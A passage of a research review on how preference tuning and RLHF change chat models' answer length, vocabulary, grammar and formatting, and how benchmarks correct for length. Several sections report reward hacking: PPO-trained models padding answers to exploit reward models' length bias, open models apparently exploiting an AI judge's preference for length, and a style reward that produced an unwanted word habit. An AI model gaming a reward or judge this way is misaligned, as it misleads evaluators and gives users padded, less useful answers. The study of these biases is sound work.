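The training program turns the class into a reward and adds it to the other rewards. The reward is higher for refusing a harmful request in the desired style and for not refusing a prompt that OpenAI knows to be harmless. OpenAI also tuned the weight of these rewards and added demonstrations for the areas it wanted to improve.

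People wrote the rubrics but did not judge the individual answers. This part of the training is therefore closer to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the habits it produced may not reflect what any labeler liked. Style was an explicit target, at least for refusals, because the rubric penalizes rambling.

An example in the technical report suggests how such changes can affect length and format. Asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early GPT-4 refused in two sentences totaling 45 words. The later version answered in 98 words, with a short warning, a numbered list of four places to look and another warning. OpenAI chose the example to illustrate fewer unnecessary refusals, and it notes that outputs vary between attempts. This change would increase the average length of answers even if labelers did not prefer longer ones, so a study of length or reading level should count refusals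 separately.

OpenAI describes using these classifiers only on safety-related prompts, so demonstrations and comparisons probably have more influence on the style of ordinary explanations. But every update changes the same parameters, so training on one kind of prompt can also affect responses to others.

### GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

OpenAI has published less about the post-training of the later models in the GPT-4 line. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it mentions aligning the model to human preferences during post-training, which fits both RLHF and DPO. The GPT-4 report states plainly that GPT-4 was trained with RLHF, but OpenAI has published no such statement for GPT-4 Turbo, which it announced in November 2023. It is reasonable to assume that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both had some form of preference tuning, given OpenAI's practice before and since, but any claim that they were trained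 with PPO, or with the same labelers as InstructGPT, would be a guess.

Models that share the GPT-4 name also differ in pretraining. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a project that generated large collections of English and Czech text with many models, lists a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 for GPT-4 and April 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo. It describes GPT-4 Turbo as a smaller variant and interprets the differences between the two as a sign of what OpenAI gave up for speed. However, OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and newer training data could also explain some of the differences.

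### Snapshots and dates

Even an exact family name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions. OpenAI releases its API models as snapshots, fixed versions that usually have a date in their names. For example, gpt-4-0314 is the version of 14 March 2023, and gpt-4-0613 is the version of 13 June 2023. OpenAI also offers shorter names, called aliases, that each point to one snapshot at a time. By 2026, gpt-4 pointed to gpt-4-0613, and gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the fourth dated version in that line. A program that requested gpt-3.5-turbo in both 2023 and 2025 would have received text from differently trained models without any change to its code.

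Post-training can differ between snapshots, including in the style it produces. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI adjusted the style of GPT-5.5 Instant without changing the model's name. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest was especially unsuitable for research because it pointed to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, which could change at any time.

A study should therefore give the full snapshot name, the system prompt, the temperature and the dates when the text was collected. Despite its mistake about text-davinci-002, *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* specifies gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gives reproducibility as the reason. The ChatGPT website adds a system prompt that users don't see, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* used GPT-3.5 to generate separate text with an imitation of ChatGPT's original prompt. For text copied from the website, the date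 may be the only clue to the model version.

### What can still be queried in December 2026

Almost none of these models still accept requests. The dates below come from several versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

| Model or snapshot | Documented training | API shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model | 4 January 2024 |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT (FeedME) | 4 January 2024 |
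| text-davinci-003 | RLHF (PPO) | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | RLHF, inferred from ChatGPT | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | RLHF | 26 March 2026 |
| davinci-002 | Base model | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | RLHF, inferred from ChatGPT | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | RLHF, inferred from ChatGPT | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | RLHF | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | Not described | 23 October 2026 |
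| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Aligned to human preferences | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Aligned to human preferences | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

OpenAI also lists an earlier date for code-davinci-002, 23 March 2023, when it withdrew its other programming models. According to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software products lose support, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo shut down on 23 October as planned.

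This leaves the two later GPT-4o snapshots and the smaller GPT-4o mini until mid-January. They are available only through the API, since OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT's model menu for 13 February 2026, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). Fine-tuned versions shut down with the models they are based on. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it does not list the models or prices.

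Researchers therefore have about six weeks left to run new prompts on GPT-4-era models, and the only ones still available are models whose post-training OpenAI has barely described. Output from the models with clearly documented RLHF is still available in stored collections such as *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, which include text from gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613. Open models such as Olmo 3 are more useful for a controlled before-and-after comparison, because their developers have released the versions from each stage of training.

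## Testing whether the training makes answers longer

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the model was "often excessively verbose". It attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimisation.

The launch post has no measurements of length, but it includes two models' answers to a question about Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote 45 words about how much he enjoyed the visit. ChatGPT wrote 180 words. It used the first 23 to point out that Columbus died in 1506, which most readers would want to know, and most of the rest to describe how much the modern US would surprise him. OpenAI trained both models with RLHF, so the example doesn't show how RLHF affects length. A proper test compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on the same prompts. The closest pair of OpenAI models, text-davinci-002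 and text-davinci-003, may also differ in their training data.

### Three training runs on an open model

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They started from public SFT versions and applied PPO in three separate runs, each with a different set of preferences. Lengths are averages in tokens.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the preferences | Length after SFT | Length after PPO |
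| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | General questions | Human labelers | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | Technical questions | Upvotes on StackExchange | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | Conversation | A model prompted to write better and worse answers | 59 | 94 |

The true growth was probably larger than measured, because the program cut answers off at about 256 tokens. Answers on Stack averaged 257 tokens, so nearly all of them reached the limit, and some of the published examples stop mid-sentence. A repeat of the test should use a limit high enough for answers to finish and report how many don't.

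Longer answers also got higher rewards, so the next step was to find out how much of the gain in reward came from length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT and PPO models within each band. Here is a simplified example with two bands and invented rewards:

| Model | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 80 answers, average 0.0 | 20 answers, average 1.0 | 0.2 |
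| PPO | 20 answers, average 0.1 | 80 answers, average 1.1 | 0.9 |

The average reward rose by 0.7, but answers of similar length improved by only 0.1. The other 0.6 came from writing more long answers, so about 14% of the gain was unrelated to length. In the real data, the share unrelated to length was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack answers were already near the length limit after SFT, so PPO had less room to raise the reward by lengthening them.

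The 2% figure is less reliable because PPO had lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contained many answers from both models. With three times the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, which still attributes most of the gain to length. But the method counts everything that comes with extra length as an effect of length, including any useful information. It also measures what the reward model scores highly, which may differ from what people prefer.

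### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. The researchers kept the KL penalty. They compared the results using AlpacaFarm, which simulates human judges with OpenAI models, including GPT-4 and text-davinci-003. The table gives the average length and the win rate against the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset.

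| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the learned reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

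With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the reward model did no better than the formula on any dataset, even though the model had learned from thousands of comparisons and the formula contains no information about quality.

The last row shows that the judges did not choose answers on length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary SFT answer, while the formula produced shorter answers that won 56% of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, since repetitive text would be unlikely under the SFT model, so the policy lengthens its answers with description instead. Win rates on WebGPT and RLCD were lower without the penalty, which fits this explanation.

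### Where the preference for length came from

The comparison data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The correlation was highest for WebGPT, even though its data favoured longer answers the least.

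To explain this, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence in each training comparison over several passes through the data. For most comparisons it stayed near zero, meaning the models had learned little from them. In most of the comparisons they predicted confidently, people had preferred the longer answer. When the models were confidently wrong, it was mostly because people had preferred the shorter one. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of new comparisons correctly, so it had probably found few other patterns. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only marginally more accurate.

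Average answer length still rose when DPO replaced PPO, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

The effect on length depends on what people are judging. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences for harmless answers, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not make answers longer. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, as GPT-4 was, could become wordier on ordinary questions and briefer on dangerous ones.

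### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried seven remedies. Four changed the reinforcement learning:

- **Stronger KL penalty:** the coefficient went from 0.04 to 0.12.
- **Reward scaling:** the program subtracted a running average from each reward and divided by the running spread.
- **Omitting long answers:** PPO made no update on answers above a length limit.
- **Length penalty:** longer answers lost some of their reward.

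The other three changed how the reward model learned:

- **Balancing:** the researchers discarded comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, for each size of length difference.
- **Mismatched answers:** they added comparisons in which a poor answer to the right question beat a good answer to a different question.
- **Dropping easy comparisons:** they trained on the half of the data that an earlier reward model had been least confident about.

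Each cell gives average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO, so 50% means equally good.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Omitting long answers | 127, 48% | no result | no result |
| Length penalty | no result | no result | 72, 44% |
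| Balancing | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched answers | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Dropping easy comparisons | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

Omitting or penalising long answers often stopped the reward from rising, which explains most of the gaps in the table. No remedy worked on all three datasets. Balancing was the best remedy on Stack, where it made answers shorter than the SFT model's and better than standard PPO's. On WebGPT, it left the reward model only 52.6% accurate, barely above chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length almost as strongly as before (0.62). Balancing seems to work when the comparisons contain a pattern other than length that the reward model can learn.

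The WebGPT results are still encouraging. Reward scaling cut the average answer length by 44% and mismatched answers cut it by about 40%, and the simulated judges rated these shorter answers about as highly as the 230-token ones.

### Growth during supervised fine-tuning

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model would exaggerate the effect of reinforcement learning, because SFT can also lengthen answers. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared three versions of LLaMA-7B on general instructions. The average length roughly tripled after SFT and rose again after PPO. (The paper calls this measure "sentence length" but interprets it as the length of the response, so it is not evidence about the length of sentences.)

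When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered in six words, the SFT model in 35 and the PPO model in 85. The PPO model's first two sentences are nearly the same as the SFT model's whole answer. Its last two sentences are about watering and sunlight, which the question didn't mention.

The SFT model in this experiment may also have learned some effects of RLHF, because its example answers came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. InstructGPT's demonstrations were short and written by people, so we can't assume that the tripling Xu and Zubiaga found applies to OpenAI's models.

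### Padding or information

These results don't show that longer answers are worse, since a longer answer can include a step, a warning or an exception that the reader needs. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate, and they give examples where the extra length helps and others where it doesn't.

In one example, the question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model answered in 29 words. After PPO, the answer was 176 words long and included a claim that muscle control helps adults "remain upright while sleeping" and a remark that falling out of bed could hurt. Another example was a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet would separate. The SFT model wrongly chose paper and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron and aluminium nails in its first six words, then continued for more than a hundred words.

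The best human evidence that length can be useful comes from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. To separate length from quality, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. This calculation produced the earlier finding that length explained about a third of the larger RLHF model's advantage over SFT. The RLHF model also beat the SFT model at every summary length they examined. RLHF had made the summaries both longer and better, at least when the limit was 48 tokens.

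In Stiennon and colleagues' data on news articles, labelers had good reasons for preferring longer summaries. They rated the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 out of 7 as a summary, and the professionally written highlights at 5.54. The three sentences were 50% longer, and a regression predicted that at equal length their rating would fall to 5.68, so length accounted for most of the gap. The researchers then read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers had preferred the three sentences by at least three points. In 13 of them the highlights had left out a key point, partly because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article.

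The link between length and ratings also differed between models. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, each additional 100 characters in a news summary was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher for the RLHF model, but only 0.38 points higher for the SFT model. This difference fits better with labelers caring about what the text contained than with their simply liking long text.

Other evidence points towards a real bias in favour of longer answers. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Overall, answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short. Some of the short answers may have been useless, but acting on a false answer can leave a reader worse off than having no answer.

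The argument tends to mix two separate claims. The first is that people want longer answers because they contain more, and the second is that a reward model can tell a long, informative answer from a long, empty one. If both were true, the learned reward model should have beaten the length formula, since it could reward length only when it added information. It didn't, at least according to simulated judges, so the experiment is stronger evidence against those reward models than against long answers.

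A direct test would vary length and content separately. For each question, a team could write four answers, with either three or six correct and relevant points, in either 100 or 200 words. Then people would compare them in pairs without knowing how they differ:

- If people want information, they should prefer six points to three at the same length.
- If they have a length bias, they should prefer 200 words to 100 even when both answers make the same points.
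- If they value brevity, they should prefer 100 words in that second comparison.

All three could be true for different people or questions, and the version someone quickly prefers might not be the one they can use best. It would therefore help to have some participants do a task with each version, and to record their errors and how long they took.

Fein and colleagues applied part of this design to reward models. They used mathematics questions because a correct answer can be cut to a minimum or lengthened without becoming wrong, and they had a language model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words. By their standard, a reward model could take length into account, but wordiness alone should not make it prefer a wrong answer. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, and some newer ones penalised them too much.

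Length can also grow without any bias in human judgement. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which the reward came from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Criteria for what an answer should include made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer answers tended to meet more of them. Criteria for what an answer should avoid showed no such link with length. The experiment helps show that a rubric that gives points for each useful item and takes none away for clutter will encourage long answers, even if every judgement is correct.

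### How evaluations correct for length

A chat model can raise its win rate in comparisons with other models by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible", it beat its own normal answers 64.3% of the time. When they asked it to be as concise as possible while including all the necessary information, it won 22.9% of the time.

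Their correction uses the same idea as the one Stiennon and colleagues applied to summaries. For each model they fit:

P(model beats baseline) = σ( a + b × tanh(d / s) + c )

- a is the difference in quality between the model and the baseline.
- d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is its standard deviation.
- b is the effect of length. The tanh function flattens out, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds less and less.
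- c adjusts for how difficult the instruction is.

The regression can estimate b because a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on some instructions and shorter on others. Suppose a = −0.4, b = 0.9 and c = 0. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, its predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.9 × 0.76), or 57%. At two standard deviations, it is 61%. When the lengths are equal, the length term is zero and the chance is σ(−0.4), or 40%. In this example, the model appears to beat the baseline only because its answers are longer. The length-controlled win rate is the predicted chance at equal lengths, averaged over all instructions.

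The table shows win rates in percent for three OpenAI models, each tested with a request for concise answers, with no extra request, and with a request for detail.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Normal: raw | Normal: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
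| gpt-4-0613 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

After the correction, asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail hardly raises its score, but asking for concise answers still lowers it by eight points. Either the correction is incomplete or the concise answers left out something useful, and we can't tell which from the regression.

The same leaderboard shows how much length varies among models that all had RLHF or something like it. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were 80% longer on average than those of gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, and the March snapshot's were about 20% longer. Correcting for length moved gpt-4-0613 up 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open models trained on preferences, which Dubois and colleagues think may have exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

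Correcting the scores brought them closer to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is modest, with a p-value of 0.07, and the votes are also biased by length.

The correction predicts what would happen at equal length, so it works badly when few of a model's answers are close to the baseline's length. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were already strong and about as long as the baseline's. The corrected win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of b lowered it to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length a model was told to aim for still moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper argues that many questions have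 no single right length, and that evaluations should state one in the prompt.

Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction in August 2024. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) describes how the site added the difference in length and three counts of formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression on votes that already produced its ranking. The length difference is divided by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of the strongest formatting feature. On that scale, a one-unit advantage in length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% when the two are otherwise evenly matched. With all four corrections, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, while the May 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from fifth to second.

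LMSYS warns that these are correlations. If working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more accurate, the regression will attribute some of the effect of accuracy to length, and the correction will over-penalise models that explain their reasoning. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length, which would avoid this problem.

### Newer measurements

Voters' preference for longer answers did not fade as they became used to chatbots, at least over a few months. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from the site's new operators, reports that the effects of style on votes were fairly stable in 2025. The effects did differ for answers from web search, so in August 2025 the site stopped correcting its search ranking for style while it investigated, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The site, now called Arena, still uses the regression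 method. In May 2026 it added corrections for two more biases, including one towards the answer on the left, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Scale AI's competing ranking also corrects for length, as well as for formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

Models that stand in for human raters also tend to favour longer answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which used pairs of rewritten answers, preference models chose the more verbose version 60.1% of the time, far less often than they chose the more structured one (89.5%). *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested five reward models on pairs of short moral scenarios. All five tended to favour the longer scenario, and each extra token raised a scenario's odds of being preferred by roughly 7 to 15%. The bias was harmless on this test because the better and worse scenarios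 had almost the same average length, and correcting for length changed accuracy by no more than 0.03.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), the most recent comparison with people, measures how much more strongly judge models favour longer answers than human judges do. The preference was 11.3 points stronger than people's in GPT-4o mini and 9.9 points stronger in Llama 3.3 70B, but about two points weaker in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. Across all the judge models, it was 4.7 points stronger on average, or 6.5 without three models whose verdicts were often unusable. A team that uses GPT-4o mini to check whether its new, shorter answers are as good as the old ones should therefore expect it to judge the new ones less favourably than readers would.

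## Testing what the training does to wording, formatting and tone

Wording, formatting and tone are harder to test than length because they involve so many features. A researcher who compares thousands of words or dozens of grammatical features will always find some large differences, and must then work out which ones come from the training. As with length, the best test compares one model's responses to the same prompts before and after preference tuning. Most published studies instead compare a base model with a finished chat model, or a chat model with human writers, so their results also include the effects of SFT.

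### Wording

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for words that become more common between a base model and its chat version. They took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and cut each one in half. Two versions of Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter open model from Meta, then continued from the first half. One was the base model. The other, called Instruct, had been through SFT and DPO. GPT-4o removed repeated sentences and stray comments from both sets of continuations, which left 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from Instruct. These are some of the words whose use increased most:

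| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 32 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17 |

The ratio for "nuanced" is the largest but not the most reliable. The base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words (0.6 uses per million), so one more use would have greatly reduced the ratio. The result for "underscore" is more reliable because the base model used it several times. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on the subject while the base model drifted from it. Instruct's tendency to stay on topic may also explain some of the other differences.

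Even so, most of the list matches the words readers complain about. Of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in Instruct's text than in the base model's. Juzek and Ward also compared Instruct's text with the real second halves of the abstracts. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did.

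This comparison can't separate the effects of DPO from those of SFT. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that Instruct also differs from the base model in its instruction tuning, safety training and preparation for using software tools, but they consider learning from human feedback the most plausible cause. They tested this with an experiment on whether people prefer text with these words.

They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords, and discarded any that fell outside 90 to 110 words or contained well-known chatbot words such as "realm". They then scored each version by adding up the percentage increases of its words and dividing by 1,000, so one use of "nuanced" added 8.3 points. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones 1.7 points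 and 104 words.

AI companies often recruit labelers in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward did the same. Of their 400 participants, 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. The participants preferred the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. This preference may not be real, but if it is, its small size doesn't count against the theory, because optimisation can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

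Juzek and Ward report a significant result (p < 0.01) from a chi-square test, which treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. They aren't independent, because each participant gave up to 20 ratings and each pair of abstracts received about 135. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and reported a test statistic of 33.2. That statistic is so large because it compares 52.4% with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

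There are two other reasons for caution. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants (46.8%), mostly for failing attention checks. They say this is in line with earlier online studies, but real labelers may be just as inattentive, and the experiment can't show what inattentive raters prefer. The preference also disappeared in the pairs where the wording differed most, those whose high-scoring version contained "nuanced". Participants chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, but they had not planned this comparison and call for more data.

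Juzek and Ward's earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), is more directly about GPT-3.5. They looked for words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that GPT-3.5 also used more than people did when it wrote abstracts. They found 21, including "intricate", "underscores" and "delves". The frequency of "delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

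Juzek and Ward found no sign that GPT-3.5 had simply copied these frequencies from its training data. The words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's abstracts. They also weren't especially common in any of the regional varieties of English the researchers checked, which is some evidence against the popular theory that "delve" comes from the English of labelers in countries such as Nigeria. But the samples, about a million words for most varieties, were too small to rule the theory out.

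In this study's preference experiment, 201 people in India compared abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written with and without the 21 words. Participants showed no significant overall preference (p = 0.174), but when the abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the version without the listed words about 58% of the time. The researchers had to exclude more data than they expected, which left only 607 ratings of the relevant pairs. They also suspect that requiring particular words made some abstracts worse. By 2024, many participants may also have known "delve" as a sign of AI writing, which OpenAI's labelers in 2022 would not have. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that raters like these words, but it is weak evidence about the people who trained GPT-3.5.

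Tests after each training stage suggest that SFT alone can give a model a favourite word. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked Olmo 3.1 32B to "Pick a word" about 200 times after each stage. The base model never chose "serendipity". The word appeared after SFT, then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning therefore reduced the habit, though anyone comparing only the base and final models would have attributed the habit to the whole training process. Choosing one word is very different from writing an abstract, and two smaller models never picked "serendipity" at any stage, so the result shows only that SFT can have this effect.

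OpenAI has traced one word habit to reinforcement learning. In 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in answers that had nothing to do with them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, its optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response as elsewhere. OpenAI found that the reward for a nerdy style consistently favoured training outputs that contained these words over outputs that didn't. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the habit then spread to ChatGPT's other modes, and OpenAI removed the reward. This is strong evidence that a reward can create a habit nobody asked for, but OpenAI has not said that the reward came from human comparisons, and the models are much newer than GPT-4.

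The evidence that RLHF causes habitual phrases such as "it's not X, it's Y" is weaker. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the rhetorical figure of correcting oneself for emphasis, says RLHF is probably the decisive cause. But it extrapolates from Juzek and Ward's findings about single words to a sentence construction, and acknowledges that it does not compare base and tuned models.

*Not X, but When* (2026) made that comparison for the Mandarin version of the phrase, using 12 open models from five families. All five families included base and SFT versions, and two also included DPO versions. Human writers used the phrase 0.94 times per 10,000 characters. The open models ranged from 0 to 1.41, with ten of the twelve below 0.5, while commercial models available through an API ranged from 2.38 to 8.68. Ordinary SFT and DPO therefore don't automatically make a model overuse the phrase.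 Something in the commercial models' training probably does, but their developers haven't published enough detail to show what.

### Grammar

Grammar is harder for a writer to adjust deliberately than vocabulary, and harder for a rater to notice. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) measured it with 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed for comparing kinds of writing. They include features such as these:

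- Present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring"
- Nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" and "consumption"
- Passives that don't name who did the action, such as "the model was fitted"

The researchers collected 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. They gave roughly the first 500 words of each to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, and asked each of these six models for 500 more. They removed texts that any model had failed to continue properly, which left 8,290. They then compared the models' continuations with the real next 500 words.

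The four tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as the human writers, and nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used passives without an agent about half as often as the human writers. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates on these features. Size made little difference to style between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. A classifier trained to identify the source of each text from grammar alone got 66% right, where guessing would get 14%. Most of its mistakes were mix-ups between two sizes of the same model.

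The tuned models matched human style less well than the base models, even though they were instructed to continue "in the same style, tone, and diction" and the base models received only the text. The tuned models therefore probably did not misunderstand the task, although their prompt also required exactly 500 words, which may have encouraged some padding.

Some differences are specific to one developer's models. Both GPT-4o models joined clauses with "and" less often than people did, while every version of Llama did so more often. The GPT-4o models also used words like "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, and the Llama models used them less often. Llama's two traits probably come from pretraining, since its base versions share them with the tuned ones.

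The same researchers found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people did. A single text can distort such counts. The smaller Llama base model used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one text. Researchers should therefore also count how many texts contain each word.

The Llama comparison is good evidence that post-training shifts grammar towards a dense style full of nouns. Like Juzek and Ward's comparison, it can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT. GPT-4o has no public base model to compare. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that little research yet exists on how instruction tuning and RLHF affect the variety of grammar in models' writing. It compares older base models with newer tuned ones, so it can't separate the effects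 of tuning from those of newer pretraining.

Sampling settings can also matter as much as the choice of model. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, which also uses Biber's approach, the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continues text matched human style very well at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, it ranked second to last. Someone comparing two models at different temperatures could easily mistake this effect for a result of training.

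### Formatting

Formatting is the easiest of these features to count. Chat models usually write it in Markdown, which uses symbols such as double asterisks around bold text, so a program can count headings, list items and bold phrases directly. Longer answers have room for more of each, so it is best to report both the rate per 1,000 words and the share of answers with any formatting.

LMArena's data show that people who vote on chatbot answers tend to choose the formatted ones. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found the same pattern in an earlier set of votes from the site. Bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone were more common in the answers voters preferred. GPT-4 favoured the same features, usually more strongly, and unlike the voters it also favoured emojis and links. The answers also differed in content and length, so these results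 don't show that voters chose answers for their formatting.

To test automatic judges more directly, Zhang and colleagues took answers with a certain kind of formatting and made copies without it. They created 200 pairs for each kind of formatting and recorded how often a judge preferred the formatted version. A judge that ignored formatting would prefer that version about 50% of the time.

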